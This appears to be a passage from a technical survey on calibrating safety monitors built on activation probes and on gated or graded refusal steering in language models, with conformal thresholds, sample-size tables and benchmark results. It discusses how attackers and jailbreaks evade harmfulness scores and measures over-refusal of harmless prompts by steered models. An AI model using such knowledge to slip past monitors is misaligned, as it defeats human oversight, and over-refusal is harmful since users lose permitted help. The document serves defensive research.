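Chang and colleagues fit Platt scaling on 175 prompts and set the thresholds on a separate 175, so that quirks of the prompts used for scaling don't influence the thresholds.

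### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control modifies the budget rule so that the budget holds for new requests, not just for the calibration set. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply it to alarms raised while a model is still writing. Their scores fall as danger rises, but the procedure below is for a gate whose score rises with harm.

1. Freeze the probe and everything else that affects the score.
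2. Score n harmless prompts that played no part in building the probe.
3. For each candidate threshold τ, count the prompts on which the gate would fire. Call this number F(τ).
4. Compute (F(τ) + 1) / (n + 1).
5. Use the lowest τ for which the result is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, collect more data.

The only change from the ordinary quantile is the added 1s, which count the next harmless request as one the gate fires on. The proof is the rank argument used above for the images. If the new request is harmless and resembles the calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The gate fires only if that rank is among the top F(τ) + 1, so the probability of a false firing is at most (F(τ) + 1) / (n + 1). The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the probe, so the guarantee holds even for a worthless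 probe with hardly any recall.

Bista and colleagues use an equivalent form. For a new email with score s they compute

p = (1 + number of harmless calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

and act if p ≤ α. This conformal p-value is not the probability that the email is harmless. It measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless email. Its advantage is that one number can serve several actions, each with its own α.

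### How many examples a strict budget needs

When the gate fires on none of the calibration prompts, (F(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) takes its smallest possible value, 1 / (n + 1). A budget of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 harmless examples. With exactly 999, the threshold can be no lower than the highest score among them.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, so the false positive rate from any one set can be higher. With 999 independent examples and a threshold at the highest score, the actual false positive rate exceeds 0.1% whenever all 999 miss the top 0.1% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.999^999, or about 37%.

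Schirmer and colleagues also test a stronger method. For each threshold they compute an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate, and they accept the threshold only if the bound is within the budget. The rate then stays within budget for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets. Gao derives the minimum sample size for a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a threshold's true false positive rate is above α. The chance that n independent harmless requests all fall below it is less than (1 − α)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

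n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence and a budget of 0.1%, the designer needs at least 2,995 harmless examples, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

| False-firing budget | Minimum for a guarantee on average | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are minimum sample sizes, and using only the minimum lowers recall. With 2,995 examples and the threshold at the highest score, the false positive rate averages about 0.03%, a third of the 0.1% limit. If scores for harmless and harmful requests follow normal curves three standard deviations apart, a gate with a 0.03% false positive rate misses about 66% of harmful requests, compared with 54% at 0.1%. To let even one calibration prompt exceed the threshold at the same confidence, the designer needs 4,742 examples. With 100,000 examples, about 83 can exceed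 it, which brings the false positive rate close to the limit.

The examples also have to be independent, and a large dataset may contain few that are. Gao tested a monitor that predicted whether an AI agent working in a web browser would fail at its task. The monitor scored each of the many actions in a task, but those actions are related. The calibration set contained only 23 independent harmless units, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% budget or even the 29 needed for 10%. Gao therefore set no threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao declined to report the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

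Designers can limit missed detections in the same way, by applying the procedure to harmful prompts and choosing the highest threshold that meets the limit. Targets for misses are usually looser, so this takes little data. Nine harmful prompts are enough to limit the miss rate to 10% on average. But a single threshold can satisfy the limits on both misses and false alarms only if the score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones well enough. When Schirmer and colleagues set strict limits on missed detections in a test on mathematical errors, the false alarm rate rose.

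### How the guarantees held up in tests

Bista and colleagues calibrated three phishing filters on 2,000 legitimate emails with a target of 1%, then tested them on emails from the same sources.

| Filter | False positives, ordinary threshold | Recall, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
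| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds met the target for all three filters, while the ordinary thresholds met it for only one. GPT-4o lost recall because its scores took only ten values, and the next lower threshold would have exceeded the target. Averaging three randomly varied ratings of each email produced 105 distinct values and raised its recall to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Activation probes should behave more like BERT, which had 1,176 distinct scores, because a probe's score is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers and seldom produces ties. At a target of 0.1%, BERT still caught 96.8% of bad emails, while Claude's recall fell to 4.0%.

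In the same study, BERT's false positive rate depended on which legitimate emails were used for calibration. With 100 emails, the rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some calibration sets led to rates above 1%. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, the monitor raises an alarm the first time a step of a response or conversation crosses the threshold. They calibrate on whole sequences, counting a harmless sequence as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, so the false-alarm budget accounts for repeated checks. Their scores came from separate models rather than activations, but the procedure works with any score.

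Both versions of the method kept false alarms within their targets on mathematical solutions and on two sets of harmful conversations. Recall varied much more. A classifier trained for the exact task caught nearly all the harmful conversations in one set, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose classifier, caught less than 80% in the other. The version that guarantees the false alarm target only on average had higher recall than the one with the confidence bound, as expected from its less cautious threshold. On the mathematical solutions, both versions flagged errors after about half of the steps, earlier than a more elaborate method that tracks accumulating evidence. One version of this more elaborate method also exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models.

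### Exchangeability

The rank argument holds only if the new request is exchangeable with the calibration prompts. This means that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any outcome, so the new request is no more likely than the others to rank near the top. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this condition. Gao points out that exchangeability is enough for the guarantee on average, but that the guarantee with 95% confidence also requires independence.

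Many ordinary practices break the assumption. A designer might calibrate on prompts that the probe saw in training, or on benchmark questions when real users write differently. Users also change what they ask about over time. Under a bound from Bista and colleagues, the false positive rate can be as high as α + ε if the harmless requests in use differ from those in the calibration set by a total variation distance of ε (the largest difference in probability that the two populations give to any event). A shift of one percentage point hardly matters when α is 10%, but when α is 0.1%, the same shift allows a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the intended rate.

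Small shifts in the data do push false positive rates above their targets. BERT, calibrated for a 1% false positive rate on legitimate emails from one archive, had a rate of 2.1% on legitimate emails from another. Chang and colleagues calibrated their refusal threshold on 75 harmless but sensitive prompts, with a target of 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least 12% of XSTest's harmless prompts exceeded the threshold. The small calibration set adds some noise, but a gap this large would be unlikely if the XSTest prompts were exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

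Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied a related use, in which a system withholds answers that are scored as unreliable, such as names extracted from a text. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate μ was above the target α. The released answers missed the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each labeled result didn't fix this at any of the seven step sizes Kotte tried. These were hard cases, because a system that starts above its target must withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of its answers, however good the score is. Reducing errors from 24% to 10%, for example, requires withholding at least 15.6% of answers.

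Limits on false firings should hold up better against attackers than limits on misses. An attacker who rewrites a harmful prompt changes its score but not the scores of harmless prompts, so the false-firing guarantee still holds unless the attacker can also tamper with the calibration set. A limit on misses depends on future attacks resembling the harmful prompts in the calibration set, which attackers have every reason to avoid.

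### From a good AUROC to a usable alarm

Gao argues that a high AUROC does not by itself make a monitor's alarms usable, and sorts claims about monitors into three levels. The first is that the activations contain information about the target, which a high AUROC on new data supports. The second is that the activations add predictive value beyond a capable monitor that reads only the text available at the same moment, which also requires showing that adding them improves on that monitor. The third is that the alarms are usable, which requires fixing a threshold on separate data and then measuring both error rates on enough new cases. Of the four monitors Gao examined, two reached the second level and two only the first. None reached the third, although every setting had a monitor with an AUROC of at least 0.87.

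Improving the AUROC can be the wrong goal. Gao retrained a probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a request, rewarding it only for good ranking at false positive rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% false positive limit, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false positive rate fell. Gao ran this exploratory test after seeing earlier results, and a version aimed at a 5% limit reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

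Gao's monitors failed for different reasons, and more calibration data would help with only some of them. The browser monitor had too few independent examples to set a threshold, which more data would solve. The refusal monitor had plenty of examples, but its harmful and harmless scores overlapped too much at a 5% budget. One of the monitors for planted instructions exceeded its 10% limit even though its threshold had an upper confidence bound of 8.9%. A result that bad would have had about a 0.2% chance if the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, which suggests that the populations differed. More examples from the original population would have made the threshold more precise without correcting for that difference.

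## Steering experiments with an on/off gate

A well-calibrated threshold controls how often a gate fires, but firing prevents harm only if the steering works. Researchers test the gate and the steering together by running the same prompts through a model with no steering, with steering always on, and with steering only when the gate fires. Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering (CAST) is an early example of gated steering that later work uses as a baseline.

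### How CAST works

CAST uses a condition vector, c, to detect harm and a behavior vector, the refusal vector described earlier, to cause refusal. To build c, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 90 harmful prompts for each of Sorry-Bench's 45 categories and matched each of these 4,050 prompts with a random harmless one from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, centered the two sets on their shared mean, and took the first principal component, the direction along which the combined data varies most. When two groups are well separated, this direction runs roughly from one to the other.

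When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation h onto c and computes the cosine of the angle between h and this projection. Apart from a function that compresses large entries in the projection, this works out as

s = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

The absolute value means that s measures how close h lies to the line through c, in either direction. Harmful prompts can therefore score higher or lower than harmless ones, depending on the layer. On Hermes 2 Pro, harmful prompts score lower, so the gate fires when the activation is almost perpendicular to c.

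Lee and colleagues used a grid search to choose the gate's layer, its threshold and whether it fires above or below that threshold. They tried every combination within the first half of the model's layers and kept the one with the highest F1. They ran the search on the same prompts they had used to extract c, not on a separate calibration set, so the best F1 was probably optimistic. They chose the steering strength and steering layers by hand. For Hermes 2 Pro, they added the behavior vector at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24.

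### CAST's results

The test used 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca, none of which had been used to build the gate. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always on | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
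| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

On Hermes 2 Pro, always-on steering raised refusals of harmful prompts by 78.7 percentage points, and gated steering raised them by 64.0, or 81% as much. Gated steering added only seven refusals on 500 harmless prompts, 1.5% of the number that always-on steering added. On the other models except Qwen 1.5 32B, gated steering produced 76% to 83% of the always-on increase in refusals of harmful prompts and 0.6% to 7% of the increase for harmless prompts.

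Qwen 1.5 32B refused ten more harmful prompts with the gate than with steering always on. If each gated answer matches either the steered or the unsteered one, steering must sometimes undo a refusal or turn it into text that the refusal detector doesn't recognize. The gate can therefore make an answer worse even when it correctly fires on a harmful prompt.

The test may have been easy. The harmful prompts used to build the gate were variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, so they closely resembled the test prompts. The harmless prompts were requests such as naming two countries that use the euro, which are easy to tell apart from attacks. The refusal detector was also broad. It counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labeled it as one or if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "illegal", "harmful" and "consequences", so a model that explained how to commit a crime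 and mentioned that it was illegal would count as having refused. The final refusal rates may therefore be too high, but the detector can't easily explain a rise of 64 points, because it also scored the unsteered models.

Lee and colleagues did not study the effect of moving the threshold. They reported only one operating point per model, chosen by F1, so we can't tell from their results how many more harmful prompts a slightly looser gate would have caught.

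Researchers tested gates for separate topics, such as hate speech and legal advice, and combined them so that the model refuses if any one fires. This lets an operator choose which topics to refuse, but the combined false positive rate is at least as high as the worst gate's and can be as high as the sum of all the gates' rates.

### SafeSwitch and REINS

SafeSwitch (Han et al., 2025) replaces CAST's cosine test with a trained probe, called a safety prober, that predicts unsafe behavior from the model's internal states. *ALTSTEER*, which proposes a competing method, tests SafeSwitch on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Across its four sets of harmful prompts combined, SafeSwitch raised refusals from 85.0% to 94.6% on Llama and from 90.4% to 94.6% on Qwen. But the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models fully answered fell from 93.6% to 78.8% on Llama and from 96.8% to 74.4% on Qwen.

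On Qwen, SafeSwitch raised refusals of harmful prompts by about 4 percentage points but reduced answers to safe prompts by 22 points. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics barely changed with SafeSwitch on either model, but collapsed with CAST in the same comparison. SafeSwitch's false refusals were concentrated on harmless questions that sound dangerous. A rival team ran this test at a single setting, and a stricter threshold might have given a better balance.

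*REINS* has a much cleaner result. When it intervenes, it switches off the sparse-autoencoder features that support the harmful answer the model has begun to give, and boosts features associated with refusal over the first tokens of the new answer. The test prompts came from GUISE, a set of 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as a request for help laundering money presented as a question about crowdfunding an independent film. The table shows percentages for Qwen3.5-4B-Base and includes two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, to check general ability.

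| | Harmful answers | Explicit refusals | MMLU-Pro score | GPQA score | Unintended output changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Always on | 26.3 | 63.7 | 45.4 | 35.1 | 26.4 |
| Gated | 26.7 | 62.7 | 49.9 | 40.0 | 0.1 |

The gate removed almost all of the side effects while raising the rate of harmful answers by only 0.4 points. That increase is about what a recall of 99.3% implies, since missing 0.7% of harmful prompts loses 0.7% of a 64-point improvement. Nearly all of the remaining 26.7% rate of harmful answers must therefore come from prompts where the gate fired but the steering failed, and a lower threshold would not help with those.

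Exam questions are easy for a gate to classify as harmless. GUISE is a harder test because each harmful prompt has a safe counterpart with the same setting, such as a question about legitimate ways to promote a crowdfunding campaign. Always-on steering increased refusals of these safe prompts, while gated steering kept refusals close to the original model's rate. The gate therefore responded to more than the setting, at least on prompts from GUISE, which also supplied its calibration data.

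### What happens when the threshold moves

*ALTSTEER* provides the missing sweep, for a gate that uses a different score. The score is the cosine between the prompt's last activation and a refusal vector, computed at each layer and averaged over all layers. The refusal vector is the difference between the model's average activation on harmful prompts it refuses and its average activation on harmful prompts it answers.

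The sweep reports precision and recall but not the false positive rate. With π as the harmful share of the test prompts, the missing figure is

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × π / (1 − π)

On Qwen2.5-7B, 39.4% of the prompts were harmful. At a threshold of zero, precision was 98.9% and recall was 80.6%, so the false positive rate was 0.806 × (0.011 / 0.989) × (0.394 / 0.606), or about 0.6%. The same calculation gives the false positive rates in the other rows.

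| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 96.7% | about 90% |
| 0 | 80.6% | 0.6% |
| +0.1 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| +0.2 | 1.0% | 0% |

The gate goes from firing on every prompt to firing on almost none as the threshold rises by 0.4 on the cosine scale. About 90% of harmless prompts score between −0.1 and 0, so lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.1 makes the gate fire on most of them and gains only 16 points of recall. More than half of harmful prompts score between +0.1 and +0.2, so raising the threshold across that interval loses nearly all of the recall. A small error in setting the threshold would therefore cause many more false firings or missed harms. The tested thresholds are also too far apart to show how the false positive rate begins to climb just below zero, which is the part of the curve a designer would care about most.

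If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the cost rule from decision theory favors lowering the threshold from +0.1 to 0 when a miss is more than roughly 250 times as bad as a false firing. Lowering it further to −0.1 is worthwhile only if a miss is more than roughly 56,000 times as bad. Zero is therefore the best of the five tested thresholds across the wide range between those ratios. Even so, most of its firings in such traffic would be false, with about 5,800 false firings and 81 correct ones per million requests. Precision would fall from 98.9% to about 1.4%.

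Even these figures may be too favorable. *ALTSTEER* does not state which harmless prompts the sweep used, but the harmful share of 39.4% exactly matches a mix of its four harmful collections, XSTest and two sets of mathematics problems. In that case, 88% of the harmless prompts were mathematics problems, and the 0.6% false-firing rate would correspond to about 12 false firings. If all of them were on XSTest's 250 prompts, the rate there would be nearly 5%.

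On Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of zero gave 76.5% recall and a false positive rate of about 2.1%. Several other rows of the Llama sweep are unusable because their accuracy does not match their precision and recall.

The choice of layer matters as much as the threshold. *ALTSTEER* keeps the threshold at zero and compares averaging over all layers with using only the last layer or only the layer where it steers. The false positive rates below come from the same formula.

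| Score | Llama: recall | Llama: false positive rate | Qwen: recall | Qwen: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 76.5% | 2.1% | 80.6% | 0.6% |
| Last layer | 88.8% | 8.9% | 85.4% | 1.8% |
| Steering layer | 90.4% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

On Qwen, the gate that reads the steering layer fires on every prompt. Its scores might still separate harmful from harmless prompts well at a different threshold.

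High recall is also weak evidence that this gate prevents harm. The gate's score is designed to be high when the model is inclined to refuse and low when it is inclined to answer, so the gate is most likely to miss the harmful requests that get past the model's own training. *ALTSTEER* steers the model to explain its refusals and suggest safe alternatives, rather than to refuse more often. With it switched on, Llama's refusals of harmful prompts went from 85.0% to 83.9%. But among answers that offered an alternative, the share that also contained harmful details rose from 8.6% to 18.0% with steering.

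In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) ran a second threshold sweep, this time measuring the model's answers. They tested AutoSteer, a probe-based gate for models that accept images as well as text. Lowering the threshold reduced the success rate of attacks from SPA-VL, a set of harmful requests with images, but it also lowered scores on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary questions about images. They chose a threshold of 0.5 as a reasonable balance.

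That balance looks much worse on other prompts. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AutoSteer cut the success rate of SPA-VL attacks from 47.2% to 8.3% and lowered the MM-Vet score only from 30.5 to 29.3. But refusals rose from 4.0% to 62.4% on XSTest's safe prompts and from 23.4% to 89.3% on OR-Bench's hard subset. FigStep attacks, which put the harmful instruction into the image as text, still succeeded 55.0% of the time, compared with 59.3% without a defense. A designer who chose the threshold using only SPA-VL and MM-Vet would miss both problems. Park and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so AutoSteer's developers might have tuned it better, but the gap between the MM-Vet and XSTest results is too large for threshold tuning to explain.

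### Is a gate better than a weaker push?

Always-on steering at full strength is a weak baseline for evaluating a gate. A designer who wants fewer false refusals could instead drop the gate and reduce the steering strength α. Changing α also trades false refusals against missed harms, and ungated steering can be selective without a detector, because a prompt that already inclines the model to refuse needs less steering. When Park and colleagues gradually increased α on one unsafe and one safe request, refusals generally began at about 0.4 for the unsafe request and 0.6 for the safe one. A fair test therefore compares the gate with ungated steering, weakened until both do the same damage to harmless requests.

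Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran this control in a study of abstention under uncertainty, which did not involve harmful requests. They asked three models 4,000 short factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and steered the models toward giving it. They counted the increase in abstentions on uncertain errors as the benefit, and the increase on questions the model would have answered correctly as the drawback. A question was an uncertain error if the model's main answer was wrong, none of five further samples was right, and at most two of them repeated the main answer.

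Their gate reads a probe at the last token of the question and fires when the score exceeds the 90th percentile of scores for correctly answered questions. They then estimated the benefit of ungated steering at the strength where its downside equaled the gate's. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Cost of gated steering | Benefit of gated steering | Benefit of weaker ungated steering |
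|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 (21 questions) | 28.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8 (4 questions) | 25.2 | 12.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.6 (4 questions) | 17.4 | 15.0 |

Gated steering did better than ungated steering at reduced strength on all three models, but the difference was large only on Qwen. The gate's advantage looks far larger when the comparison is with ungated steering at full strength. On Llama, the gate cut the side effect of steering from 7.5 points to 2.5, but lowering the strength without a gate would have achieved most of that reduction. The side effects measured for Qwen and Gemma rest on four questions each, so one or two different answers could noticeably change the comparison.

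On Llama, raising the threshold from the 75th to the 97.5th percentile reduced the cost from 63% to 19% of the cost of full ungated steering, but the benefit fell from 91% to 54%. No setting on Llama met the preset target of keeping at least 80% of the benefit at no more than half of the cost. Qwen met it between the 85th and 95th percentiles, but Gemma did not meet it at any threshold tested.

Reading activations wasn't clearly necessary, either. Sadeghi and Becker built a second gate from the entropy of the model's first answer token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On Llama, this gate kept 90% of the benefit with 46% of the downside and met the target the probe had missed. On Qwen, it did worse than the probe.

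It is uncertain how far this carries over to harmful requests. Models are easily steered away from answers they are uncertain about. Even a random push raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7 to 9 points in Llama and Qwen, so weak ungated steering is a strong competitor to gating. A jailbroken model may need a hard push to refuse, which would give a gate a larger advantage.

The closest evidence on harm comes from Park and colleagues, who compared fixed steering strengths with a version of their method that adjusts the strength to each request's estimated risk. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, weak fixed steering left the SPA-VL attack success rate at 38.1%, with an MM-Vet score of 30.1. Medium fixed steering reduced the attack success rate to 18.5% but lowered the MM-Vet score to 23.9. The risk-adjusted version reduced the attack success rate to 7.6% and kept the MM-Vet score at the original 30.5. This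 supports selective steering in general more than an on/off gate in particular, and it relies on MM-Vet, which did not detect AutoSteer's false refusals. None of the on/off designs here has been tested on harmful requests in a comparison that holds side effects equal.

### Small models and curated prompts

All the models in these experiments are open and have between 1.8 and 32 billion parameters. Many refuse little on their own, and NeuralDaredevil is built on a model whose refusal behavior had been deliberately removed. *REINS* used models without chat training. A gate has a lot of room to help such models. In CAST's results, the gate raised refusals by 64 percentage points on Hermes 2 Pro but by only 6 on Qwen 1.5 32B, which already refused 80.7% of the same prompts. CAST's main test also left out jailbreaks, where a gate could still help a well-trained model.

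The prompt sets are large enough to compare designs but too small to verify a very low false refusal rate. CAST refused 12 of 500 harmless prompts (2.4%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Even zero refusals out of 500 would rule out only rates above 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The difference between always-on and gated steering is far too large to be due to chance, but these experiments can't show that a gate would stay within the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set for ordinary conversations.

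The harmful prompts also stay the same when the defense changes, whereas an attacker would adapt. GUISE comes closest to simulating a determined attacker, because a language model revised its prompts until Qwen3.5-4B-Base usually gave harmful answers. But the revisions targeted the model without a gate, so the prompts were not revised to evade the harmfulness score.

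## Steering experiments with a graded or learned response

An on/off gate steers a request barely above the threshold as strongly as one far above it, and doesn't steer a request barely below it at all. Several methods instead vary the steering with the activation. Some do better than a gate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but they can also alter responses to ordinary requests that a gate would leave unchanged. Each method still has a cut-off.

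A simple picture of refusal explains why the trade-off survives. Suppose a model refuses once its activation lies far enough along the refusal direction. Let a be a request's position before steering, t the point where refusal begins, and λ(s) the push for a request with harmfulness score s. The model refuses when

a + λ(s) > t

A gate makes λ(s) jump from zero to full strength at the threshold, while a graded method makes it rise gradually. In both cases, every request ends up on one side of t. A graded method may use a and s together more efficiently and do less damage to the answers the model still gives. But as long as some harmful and harmless requests have similar values of both a and s, both false refusals and missed harms will remain.

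*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several refusal directions at a range of steering strengths. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts both increase with strength across the whole range, so adjusting strength alone doesn't separate the two kinds of prompt.

### Setting the strength from the score

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, add two vectors to every activation, each with its own strength:

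h' = h + λ_r · v_r + λ_c · v_c

The first vector pushes toward refusal and the second toward compliance. To set λ_r, they took harmful prompts that the model had answered and measured how hard they had to push before it refused each one. The required strength rose almost linearly as a prompt's position p_r on the refusal direction moved further from refusal, so they fitted a line:

λ_r = w_r · p_r + b_r, with w_r negative

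They set λ_c the same way, using harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused. It depends on p_c, the prompt's position on the line from answered harmful prompts to answered harmless ones:

λ_c = w_c · p_c + b_c

The refusal push is not very selective, because the fit gives each prompt roughly the strength required for refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, λ_r averaged 0.09 on ordinary instructions, about the same as on one family of jailbreaks. The compliance push better separates harmless prompts from jailbreaks, averaging 0.22 to 0.32 on three harmless test sets and at most 0.10 on any jailbreak. Without it, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that Llama answered fell from 97.8% to 74.4%, while jailbreak refusals hardly changed. In the published formula, v_c is v_r multiplied by a number at each layer, so AdaSteer amounts to a single push along the refusal direction that can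 be positive or negative.

Steering toward compliance can correct the model's own false refusals, which a gate that only induces refusal can't do. With AdaSteer, Gemma-2-9B answered 92.8% of harmless questions that sound alarming, up from 86.3% without it. But Qwen2.5-7B answered 91.1%, down from 95.0%.

Zhao and colleagues put upper and lower limits on both of the strengths set by the fitted lines, because extreme steering can make the output incoherent. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in two small Qwen3 models, refusals of unsafe requests peaked at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5 and then fell to nearly zero as the strength increased. A graded method without an upper limit could therefore fail on the prompts that it steers most strongly.

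Park and colleagues use an S-shaped curve instead of a line in their method for models that accept images. It first adds a short description of the image and a safety instruction to the request. It then compares the model's probabilities for the first few output tokens with those typical of a refusal, which gives a similarity S. The risk score that scales the push is

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(S − S₀)))

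where k sets the steepness and S₀ is the average similarity over a calibration set. A request with S = S₀ gets half the full push, so S₀ acts as a soft threshold. Like a threshold chosen by F1, it depends on the mix of calibration examples. If harmless requests average 0.1 and harmful ones 0.7, S₀ is 0.4 for an equal mix but 0.16 when only a tenth are harmful.

In their tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method lowered attack success by an average of 19.4% compared with earlier defenses that need no retraining. On the SPA-VL attacks, it beat AutoSteer, an on/off gate, by less than one percentage point.

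### Steering in either direction

Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, also steer toward compliance, but they choose the direction with a hard switch. They used a version of Llama 3 8B trained to begin each refusal with a token naming one of five reasons, such as a safety concern or an incomplete request. For each reason they computed a refusal vector v_k, the difference between average activations on prompts of that kind and on harmless prompts. The method picks the vector for the refusal token that the model is most inclined to produce, and a linear probe decides its sign:

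h' = h + αv_k if the probe's probability is at least θ

h' = h − αv_k otherwise

This increased refusals of harmful prompts by 14.2% and reduced refusals of harmless ones by 13.7%, averaged over several benchmarks. A single vector that combined all five directions gave smaller improvements (12.9% and 8.9%). "Harmful" is used broadly here and includes requests for personal experiences that a model can't truthfully claim to have.

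The threshold θ maximizes recall minus the false positive rate. This weights the two error rates equally, so when harm is rare it treats one miss as far worse than one false firing. Misses also lead to more harm than with an ordinary gate, because the method pushes the model toward answering a missed request instead of leaving the request alone. Suppose the probe misses 25% of harmful requests and the model would normally answer 10% of those. The model then answers 2.5% of all harmful requests because the probe missed them. If the push makes it answer 30% of the missed requests, that share rises to 7.5%. The system that Chang and colleagues calibrated avoids some of this risk by using two thresholds and leaving requests between them alone.

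### A push that nearly vanishes on harmless activations

Sheng and colleagues criticize threshold gates as "largely heuristic". Designers craft the conditions by hand, and no theory explains why those conditions should hold up on new attacks or new harmless prompts. Their alternative, AlphaSteer, multiplies each activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

h' = h + λΔh

Δh is meant to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for malicious ones. The matrix is built in four steps.

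1. Collect activations from 14,000 harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H.
2. Find the principal directions of HHᵀ. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which is the sum of the squared distances that the harmless activations extend along it.
3. Keep the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, and build a projection P that removes everything else from an activation. Harmless activations have almost nothing in the remaining directions, so Ph is close to zero for them.
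4. Learn a second matrix M such that MPh is close to r for 2,000 malicious prompts, with a penalty on large values, and set Δ = MP.

A direction with an eigenvalue of exactly zero is in the null space. If harmless activations have no component along a direction, no rule based only on that direction can affect them. But Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, and those from 14,000 varied prompts will usually extend at least slightly in every direction, leaving nothing in the exact null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a fixed share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. A larger share gives the method more directions for recognizing malicious prompts, but harmless activations extend further along the added ones. This share, the steering layers and λ are all empirical choices, much like a threshold. The researchers chose the share and the layers by looking at how well the pushes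 for harmless and malicious prompts separated, and they set λ to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.14 on their three models.

AlphaSteer is also closer to a gate than its matrix suggests. The target in step 4 is the same vector r for every malicious prompt, and the published solution then simplifies to

Δh = (w · h) r

where w is a single list of weights. AlphaSteer thus computes a linear score, much as a probe does, and uses it as the strength of an ordinary refusal vector. The theory constrains how the method finds w. It keeps w · h near zero on activations like those in H, but it can't guarantee this for other harmless requests.

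The tests of AdaSteer and AlphaSteer used the same three models. Each used seven jailbreaks, six of which were the same. The seventh was translation into low-resource languages for AdaSteer and an automatic prompt-rewriting attack for AlphaSteer. Both tests included CAST for comparison. The table gives the average percentage of attacks refused, calculated from the results for each jailbreak.

| Model | CAST, in AdaSteer's test | AdaSteer | CAST, in AlphaSteer's test | AlphaSteer |
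|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 92 | 83 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 92 | 67 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 86 | 73 | 98 |

Both methods beat CAST by a wide margin, but CAST's own scores differ almost as much between the two tests. On the six shared jailbreaks, CAST stopped 39% of attacks on Gemma in one test and 79% in the other. Each team configured CAST for its own test, so the scores partly depend on how well each team did so.

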